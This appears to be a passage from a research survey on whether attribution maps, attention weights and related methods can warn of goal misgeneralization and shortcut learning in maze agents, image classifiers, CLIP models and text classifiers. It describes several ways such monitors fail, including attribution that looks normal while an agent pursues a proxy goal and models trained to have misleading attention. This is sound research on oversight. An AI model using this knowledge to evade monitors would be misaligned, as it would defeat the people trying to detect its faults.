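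Agents built on language models raise the same problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behavior alone cannot show whether an agent is pursuing a goal, because an agent that is pursuing it may still fail by acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. The researchers therefore decoded a map of a gridworld from the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and judged the model's moves against that map.

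### Channel 121: the same signal with a different meaning

A follow-up analysis of the maze network looked at its last convolutional layer, which feeds the two final layers that choose a move. The analysis began with two mazes that differ by a single wall, so the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. The total activity of channel 121 was about 35 when the way to the cheese was up and about 10 or less when it was not.

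The same pattern held across random mazes, but only while the cheese stayed in its training area. With the cheese in that area and the channel's activity above 30, the cheese was almost always up from the fork, and the agent went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but usually the cheese was in the other direction. Channel 73 does the same for "right". When it was highly active at a fork, the results were:

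| | Cheese in the training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent went right | 98% | 98% |
| Cheese was to the right | 98% | 33% |

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because forks in the first group of mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

The next test checked whether channel 121 causes the upward moves by comparing the original agent with a copy in which the channel was always zero. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner, so the agent rarely needed to go up. Over 1,000 mazes, zeroing the channel raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is good evidence that the channel drives the agent upward. However, the edit is not a general fix, because going up does the most harm in these mazes, and the edit would presumably hurt the agent if the cheese were above it.

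The final layers respond to the channel in much the same way in both settings. Suppose each unit of activity in channel 121 adds 0.1 to the score for going up. At an activity of 35, gradient×input gives the channel an attribution score of 3.5 whether the cheese is up or down. Someone monitoring attribution at this layer would see nothing unusual while the agent walked away from the cheese, because the agent's reliance on the channel has not changed. The attribution score does not measure the relation between the channel and the cheese, which has changed.

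The cause must lie earlier in the network, in whatever activates the channel on the way to the corner. Attributing the channel's activity to the pixels might reveal it. For example, the channel might respond to the cheese in training mazes and to the walls elsewhere. The analysis did not settle this. But such a shift between inputs would come too late to be a warning, like the coin's score in CoinRun.

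Conversely, a network can change internally while its behavior stays the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent to take the shortest path across a grid and tracked an estimate of the network's complexity. After the agent had learned to go straight to the goal, its policy barely changed but the estimate kept falling, so treating every internal change as a warning would have caused a false alarm.

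### Why a corner is hard to see in an attribution map

As with "move right" in CoinRun, no particular pixels stand for "top right". The agent has to locate the corner from the edges of the maze and use the walls to find a route there. An agent seeking only the cheese would need much the same walls in training, because the cheese was always near the corner. High attribution scores for those walls would therefore fit either goal.

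Attribution to the cheese is not much help as a clue either. This network does track the cheese, so an attribution map of a training maze would presumably highlight it, and correctly. But the agent also tends to go to the corner, and the map would not show at which forks it would choose the corner over the cheese. The coin's score in CoinRun was misleading partly because it described the value estimate and not the policy, but in the maze even a perfectly faithful score for the policy could be falsely reassuring.

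The team's attempts to isolate the two goals show the difference. They could delete the cheese from the image and record what changed inside the network, but they could not delete the corner. Turner, who supervised the project, instead altered the walls so that the agent could reach a higher square in the corner, and recorded the resulting change in the network. Adding that change to the network's activity drew the agent toward the corner. But when Mini and colleagues subtracted it, the agent was no less likely to go there, even though they had a specific goal in mind and full access to the network.

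Reliance on position is easier to detect when the agent receives position as a separate input. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press one of four colored buttons, with a display showing which color to press. The buttons never moved, so the agent could memorize the correct arm positions. Its inputs included a camera image, joint angles and other body signals, and the body signals, including joint angles, received more attribution than the image. In agents trained with buttons that shifted at random, the buttons received significantly more attribution, which is consistent with the fixed-button agents relying on position. However, the agents trained with shifting buttons performed far worse at their harder task, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so part of the difference may reflect how much each group had learned.

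### Goals that differ in something visible

In a second maze task, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned to seek the color rather than the shape.

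Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the explanation was more arbitrary than that. They first noticed that in the original test, shrinking the image to the size the agent receives erased the lines about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents. The first experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, here, its training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem.

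The likely reason is that an image stores yellow as red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red values, the green values or both. A green line looks just like the training line to an agent that uses the green values, but it is hard to see for one that uses the red values, which makes the yellow gem the better match. On plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line and the rest a green one. This preference explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents favored the yellow gem over the red line.

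Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred all this from behavior, but attribution might have revealed it before any new object appeared. Suppose one agent gives the red and green values of a yellow pixel weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. This is the same as the two-feature model, and gradient×input would distinguish the two agents on an ordinary training image. But a heat map that adds up the attributions for each pixel's three color values would show a total of 1 for both agents. Someone would see the difference only by keeping the colors separate, which people have little reason to do unless they already suspect the problem.

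Chance also limits how far such a result generalizes. Out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An attribution map describes the agent it came from and may not describe another agent trained in exactly the same way.

Beylier and colleagues came closer to testing whether attribution can predict choices between visible objects. They trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls. Returning the second ball earned a reward in one version and nothing in another. By the end of training, agents rewarded for the second ball gave it the most attribution, while the others gave the most to the first ball. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more attribution, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colors. Agents that had never earned anything from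 the second ball still gave it some attribution and sometimes went for it. The scores therefore reflected an unrewarded habit, but the researchers had labeled both balls in advance, and a corner could not be labeled that way.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young instead predict an agent's preferences from what it trained on, without looking inside it. In a simplified version of their model, each color and shape has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its two weights. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target by increasing both weights equally. With a target of 4, an agent trained on a red cross ends up with a weight of 2 for red and 2 for cross. If it then trains on a red ring, that object already has a value of 2 from its color, so both weights rise by only 1, to 3 for red and 1 for ring. This agent would choose a black cross over a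 black ring, even though it trained on a ring most recently.

The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents using 57 shared parameters. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less overall than the example might suggest.

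The example also shows a limit of input attribution. Mazes from the second stage contain no crosses, so attribution has no cross pixels to score and would not reveal the agent's attraction to crosses on any image from its current training. A probe set would have to include objects from earlier stages to reveal it. Training history can suggest which objects to include, but it may not predict what a particular agent will do. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can reverse a preference, and Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed.

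### A policy that people can read directly

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) did find that a gridworld agent depended on fixed positions before test levels exposed it. The paper trained an agent whose whole policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question checks whether a certain object is on a certain square of the agent's 3×3 field of view. The agent had to get past lava to reach a goal, and neither the lava nor the goal ever moved.

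The agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. It followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and it avoided stepping into lava. The researchers concluded that it would not cope with a different layout, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included checks on where the goal was, and the new agent solved the randomized levels.

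This is a real advance warning, because the evidence was present while the agent still behaved perfectly. That evidence was the absence of any dependence on the goal, which attribution might also have shown as a score near zero for the goal on every input. But this gridworld was built to test for misgeneralization, so the researchers had good reason to look. It is also a doubtful case of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing another goal.

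Reading a tree avoids the question of faithfulness only if the tree is the policy itself. A more common method trains a neural network first and then fits a tree to imitate it. In the same study, imitation trees scored −854 at best on a pendulum-balancing task, against −191 for an ordinary network and −323 for a tree trained directly. A tree that performs so differently from the network may not describe the network's policy. The directly trained tree also performed worse than the network on a spacecraft-landing task, scoring −57 against the network's 241.

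*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same case study, notes that trees have serious limitations with images and text. The cheese-seeking agent works from images, so a readable policy for it would first need a way to turn the picture into a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent started from such a list, which is how they found that it depended on the opponent's paddle. But they acknowledge that their lists do not yet cover the layout of a maze, which includes its corners.

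## Image classifiers with known and planted shortcuts

Image classifiers are an easier test for attribution than maze agents, because a shortcut in a photograph is often something an attribution map can highlight. Researchers can also plant a shortcut and check the maps against a known answer. However, this is research on ordinary shortcut learning, not goal misgeneralization.

### The photographer's tag

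*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) did much to make attribution attractive for this purpose. It compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The network's mean average precision was 72.1%, against 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier, but on horses the two scored almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

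The team explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already used to look for flaws in the same benchmark. The method passes the output score back through the model one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until every pixel has a score. The pixel scores add up to the output score. The network's highest scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. The people who built the benchmark had not noticed these tags.

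Editing the pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. When the team removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier called the car a horse. Ordinary testing had missed this reliance because the test pictures had the same tags. Researchers call such behavior a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them.

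Several things made this shortcut easy for a person to see. The tag was small and always in about the same place, so even a map averaged over all the horse pictures had a bright spot in that corner. A line of text obviously has nothing to do with horses. The pictures the team inspected contained the tag, and a second model with nearly the same precision had a very different map. The classifier's use of water to recognize boats is harder to judge because most boats are on water. However, it did label a shipwreck on dry land as an airplane.

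The network had a shortcut too. It accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Pictures of airplanes usually got plain blue padding, and the network learned to use it. The researchers looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found the shortcut only after a program sorted the maps into clusters, which let them inspect a few typical strategies instead of thousands of pictures. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. The network was therefore a flawed baseline for judging the Fisher vector classifier.

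### A test with planted shortcuts

Published cases in which attribution exposed a shortcut can't show how often it fails, because researchers rarely write about maps in which they noticed nothing. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted shortcuts in the training data themselves. They used three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. In each task they added one artifact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. They trained both a small network and a larger standard one, ResNet-50, with five random seeds for each condition.

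To verify that the models relied on the artifacts, the researchers took images that a model did not assign to the affected class, added the artifact, and measured the share whose prediction changed to that class, which they called the spurious score. They classified models that scored above 0.85 as shortcut models and models that scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class as clean. The score does not depend on any explanation method, so it can be used to check the explanations.

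The researchers tried four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which drops negative signals on their way back through the network). They compared the attribution maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

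They made three main comparisons. The first, for known signals, compares a shortcut model's map of an image containing the artifact with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. High similarity is good. The "cause for concern" measure compares a shortcut model with a clean one on images without the artifact. High similarity is bad, because the maps would not alert anyone. The "false alarm" measure uses a clean model on images with the artifact, and one version compares its maps with the same ideal map. High similarity is bad here too, because the map highlights something the model does not use. These are the average results for hand X-rays:

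| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps were reasonably good at confirming that a classifier relied on a tag when someone already suspected it did. They failed to confirm reliance on the blurred background, even when someone suspected it. A blur has no outline or color of its own, so a viewer would presumably struggle to recognize it in a map.

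The false alarms are just as serious. In the dog task, the gradient maps of clean models resembled the tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71). With integrated gradients, the figures were 0.77 for clean models and 0.79 for tag-reliant ones. A bright tag in a map was therefore almost no evidence of whether the model used it. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

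Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert someone who had only untagged images and did not know what to look for. Their numbers are less clear, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own rule of thumb, which means the shortcut models' maps did differ from the clean models' maps. That difference would be a useful warning only if it were larger than the difference between two clean models trained from different seeds, and if a person could tell from it that something was wrong.

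### Other explanations and a test with people

The same study tested two alternatives to attribution maps. In one, called concept activation, researchers collect images that share a feature, find the direction in the model's internal activity that separates them from other images, and measure whether moving in that direction raises a class's score. For the hand X-rays, the medical concepts were parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method detected models that relied on it without falsely flagging clean models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the medical concepts, shortcut models and clean models looked the same, so the method works only if someone thinks of the right concept first.

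The other alternative ranks training images by how much they influenced a given prediction. If the test image had a tag, a shortcut model's most influential training images tended to have one too. A common quality score for such rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. This score was misleading because it improved in shortcut models, so a defective model can score better than a sound one.

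The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on an artifact and others did not. The median answers for shortcut models were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
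| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the shortcut model. The explanations had some effect without a warning, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave clean models a median rating of 4 and shortcut models a 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who chose it had not identified a fault. People who saw influential training images gave clean models a 3 as well, so those images seem to have made them doubt models in general.

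### Explanations contain more than people can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations might contain useful information even if people and similarity measures miss it. They also found that, in a simple synthetic test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the similarity measure for known signals, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps, so the score alone was not enough to tell that the noise maps were worthless.

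They instead train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a shortcut model or a clean one. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models left out of its training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. The best possible classifier would have an average error in bits (cross-entropy) of 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if shortcut and clean models produce explanations with the same distribution, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for this to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

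They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artifacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artifact they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. The second classifier learned from 70 of each, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each. The attribution maps came from integrated gradients. Overall accuracy was:

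| | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Images without the artifact are the most relevant to early warning because they resemble what someone would have before the shortcut caused trouble. On dSprites, maps of such images revealed the shortcut 84% to 90% of the time for images in the affected class, but only 59% to 69% of the time for images in other classes. On 3dshapes, accuracy was at least 98% in both cases, although people could see nothing unusual in the maps. Even noise over the whole image, which like the blur has no specific location, left a detectable trace. These figures are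 for single explanations, so combining many from the same model would presumably improve detection.

This method is hard to use as a warning system because the classifier needs examples of clean models. Developers who can train 70 clean models already have data without the shortcut and could deploy one of those models. They would also need 70 models with the shortcut, so they would have to know what it is. Each classifier was trained to detect reliance on a single artifact, so the results do not show whether one trained on squares would recognize a model that relies on stripes. The inspected image did not have to contain the artifact, but the artifact was otherwise known.

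A single trusted model, such as an earlier checkpoint, is a more realistic reference. But the large sample allowed the classifier to separate differences caused by the shortcut from those caused by the random seed. With one model on each side, a developer would see that the maps differ without knowing why. A trusted reference may also have faults of its own, as the padding shortcut in Lapuschkin and colleagues' network shows.

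### When the missing patch causes the error

In the horse pictures, the shortcut was present in the image being inspected, but often a network makes an error because the shortcut is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images that showed sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often called the sheep in them cows. They applied Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method that highlights the regions of an image most important for a class. For a misclassified sheep, it mainly highlighted the sheep, which doesn't help explain why the network was wrong.

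For example, suppose a model calculates 0.2 × animal + 0.8 × patch − 0.5, where "animal" is 1 for a sheep and 0 for a cow, and "patch" is 1 if the red square is present and 0 if it is absent. The model classifies the image as a sheep if the result is positive. A training image of a sheep with the patch gives 0.5, so the model classifies it correctly. A sheep without the patch gives −0.3, so the model classifies it as a cow. For this second image, gradient×input assigns 0.2 to the animal and 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the patch, so the map shows only the animal. The plain gradient for the patch would still be 0.8 in this model. In a real network, however, the gradient at a corner without a patch describes the effect of slightly changing the pixels there, not of adding a red square. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier may have detected such traces, among other things, in images without artifacts, but a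 person would not recognize them as a patch.

Bacha and George instead make a map of the training image. They calculate how the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error on a training image, do the same for the test image, and take the cosine of the angle between the two changes. A high cosine means that learning from the training image helps with the test image. The gradient of this cosine with respect to each pixel of the training image shows which regions are responsible for the influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares. When the researchers put the square on a larger fraction of the training images, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's share of the attribution rose.

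They also tested the maps by altering the training images. For each of 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they kept only the 20% of training pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one more step. The test image's loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of pixels. The maps' advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%.

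The sheep experiment began with a misclassification, so the lead time was zero. The validation images had no red squares either, so ordinary validation accuracy would have revealed a problem first. Using the method on images that the network still classified correctly could give an earlier warning, but someone would then have to search the influential training images for anything odd, and they might miss a blurred background there too.

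### Larger vision models

Many developers now build classifiers on top of general-purpose vision models, so a shortcut in one such model can spread to many classifiers. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended relevance propagation to these models. A general-purpose model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the extended method scores pairs of regions, one from each image, to explain why two images have similar lists. In PubMedCLIP, a medical model, X-rays of COVID-19 patients had similar lists largely because both images had written annotations. A classifier built on this model had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, but on the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it.

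CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, relied on a logo in photographs of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every truck picture reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0% on the same pictures. Because the method explains similarity and needs no labels, developers could use it before building a classifier on the model. This would give them useful warning before the first wrong diagnosis, although a person would still have to notice that a logo or an annotation is irrelevant.

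Kauffmann and colleagues also exposed a shortcut that people could not have seen in an ordinary pixel map. They studied a simple detector of factory defects that compares each photograph with pictures of defect-free products. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted real defects, with some unexplained attribution in the background. When the researchers also attributed the output to coarse and fine detail, they found that the background attribution came from the finest detail. They then switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Attribution can therefore reveal a shortcut this diffuse, but only if researchers think to use suitable units.

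Attributing outputs to a model's internal features avoids having to choose the units by hand. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) did this for several sizes of CLIP in *From What to How*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few latents from a long list. Each latent is a direction in that activity and often matches a recognizable concept. They scored each latent with the equivalent of gradient×input. Removing the highest-scoring latents reduced the output faster than removing those chosen by the other methods they tried.

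They then applied this to a skin-cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. One of the latents that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" represented a red hue in the background. The team confirmed its role by adding red to the test images, which lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. A color cast has no outline, so a heat map would probably not have made it obvious. The latent was visible while the classifier was running on unaltered images, so this is a better example of advance warning than the sheep.

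Dreyer and colleagues also built an automatic alarm that needs no clean model. For each latent, they recorded the mean and standard deviation of its attribution on ordinary images of a class. They flagged a latent on a new image if its attribution was more than three standard deviations above that mean. People then inspected the flagged latents and found over 220 cases in which CLIP confused a class with something else, such as the bird and the machine both called "crane". Larger versions of CLIP were more robust but had the same kinds of problem. Like other methods that detect shifts between inputs, the alarm would treat a shortcut present throughout the reference images as normal. The red hue was found in a list of the strongest latents, not as an outlier.

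*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) looks for shortcuts without using gradients or latents. The method removes each of an image's 196 patches in turn and records how much the model's confidence falls. It then divides the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it, so a ratio above 1 suggests that the strongest evidence lay outside the object. The method found images in which the model relied on a watermark. Three models with the same architecture but different training had average ratios of 0.35, 0.64 and 0.68 on images that all three classified correctly.

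However, high ratios often did not indicate a harmful shortcut. The "space bar" class had one of the highest ratios because the model understandably used the rest of the keyboard. Ping-pong balls and hockey pucks also ranked high, since they can be too small to recognize without the surrounding scene. Some high ratios came from incorrect bounding boxes. The ratio can be used to rank thousands of images for a person to check, but it measures reliance on anything outside the box, whether harmful or not.

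*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, has the opposite problem, an alarming signal without a demonstrated effect. It examined attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer that set how much one position draws on another. In one widely used model, a single attention head concentrated on text in the corner of the image instead of the lungs in 62% of 200 X-rays. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half. But when they disabled the corresponding head in a classifier trained on X-rays, only 5% of diagnoses changed, and they changed about as often in images where the head had concentrated on the lungs as in images where it had concentrated on the text. Disabling two other suspicious heads gave the same pattern.

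Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model stores information about the text in many places, so a dangerous shortcut remains when they remove a few of them. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that does not use the text for its diagnoses. The head already focused on the text in the general-purpose model, before any training on X-rays, which suggests that it responds to high-contrast detail and not to a learned sign of disease. Fine-tuning on 200 X-rays raised the share of images where it did this only from 61.5% to 62.5%, so comparing the model before and after would have shown almost no shift. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test for the shortcut more directly.

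## Text classifiers: whether attention and attribution scores show reliance

In the chest X-ray study, heavy attention to text in the image was poor evidence that the diagnoses depended on it. Researchers who study text classifiers encountered this problem earlier and have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights show what a model relies on. Their experiments, like the image experiments, concern ordinary classifiers, not goal misgeneralization. But a monitor that tracks attention or attribution scores can only work if those scores follow what the model relies on.

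### How a model computes attention weights

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 experiments begin with an encoder, which reads the text and turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The attention layer then gives each hidden state a score s and converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

This function, called softmax, produces positive weights that add up to 1. For three words with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to a final layer that makes the prediction.

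People read these weights as importance because they look like percentages, the model computes them anyway, and coloring each word by its weight makes a readable picture. In one negative movie review, a classifier gave a lot of weight to the word "waste", which seems like a good reason for a negative prediction.

However, the weights apply to hidden states, not to words. Many of these classifiers have a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. Suppose the word "waste" makes the review negative, and the encoder copies that signal to every position, so that each hidden state alone would give an output of −4. The weighted average is then −4 whatever the weights are. The model would make the same prediction with 90% of the weight on "the" as with 90% on "waste", although only deleting "waste" would change that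 prediction.

### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how often something like this happens. They trained classifiers on movie reviews, news stories, hospital discharge notes and other texts, and trained other models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention shows reliance, it should agree with other measures of importance, and moving it to different words should change the output.

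They ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. They did this for models with a recurrent encoder and for simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer. These are some of the average correlations:

| Texts | Recurrent encoder | Words processed separately |
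|---|---|---|
| Negative movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Online posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Discharge notes of diabetes patients | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news stories | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Deleting one word at a time and recording the change in output gave similar results for the recurrent models. Jain and Wallace do not treat either measure as ground truth, but the two generally agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention.

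Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times. For the movie review containing "waste", the median change in output was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights that differed by close to the maximum possible amount. In the movie review, the new weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the output was effectively the same.

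One exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in discharge notes. When it found signs of diabetes, moving the attention changed its output, probably because a few words are very strong evidence of the disease. A shortcut that consists of one telltale word might behave the same way, so attention could be more useful for finding such shortcuts than the averages suggest.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test by asking only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter, not how those states relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer.

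Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item, which is some support for attention as a measure of reliance. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label. The last attention layer in these models weighs whole sentences, often ten or fewer per text, so one might expect the top sentence to matter more.

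Serrano and Smith then removed items until the label changed, either in order of attention or in order of the output's gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Together with Jain and Wallace's correlations, this suggests that attention is a poor guide to reliance in large part because the encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer weighs them.

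Labels probably also rarely changed because the inputs were redundant. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Redundancy also makes label changes a poor test for reliance on a proxy. Model B in the two-feature example has weights of 0.1 on the intended feature and 0.9 on the proxy. Removing the proxy from the training input (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0.1, which is still positive, so the label stays correct even though the model relies almost entirely on the proxy. A monitor would need to record the size of the output as well as the label.

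### A reply with stricter tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without changing the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false. In their view, whether attention is an explanation depends on whether "explanation" means an account that people find plausible or a faithful account of how the model reached its output. Monitoring a model for a proxy goal requires a faithful account.

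Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to the tasks with two labels. One test forces all the attention weights to be equal, to check whether a model needs attention at all. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news stories, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on posts about hockey and baseball. Attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it, so they dropped both datasets. The hockey and baseball posts had also produced the lowest correlation in the table above, so that result is little evidence about models that do need attention. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

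Another test measures how much attention varies by chance, using eight models that differ only in their random seed. Attention was similar across seeds for short movie-review sentences but varied a lot for discharge notes without a diabetes diagnosis. For those notes, a large shift in attention between two models may reflect only the seed.

In the third test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context, and checked whether the weights helped it. The fourth trained a complete new model to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The table gives the simpler model's F1 score with weights from different sources, including this adversarial model:

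| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie-review sentences | Full movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights were evidently not arbitrary, since they helped a model with a different design. The adversarial weights were mostly much less useful, but the adversarial models themselves worked well. One scored 0.906 on full movie reviews, about the same as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69. Developers can therefore train a model to have misleading attention without making it less accurate.

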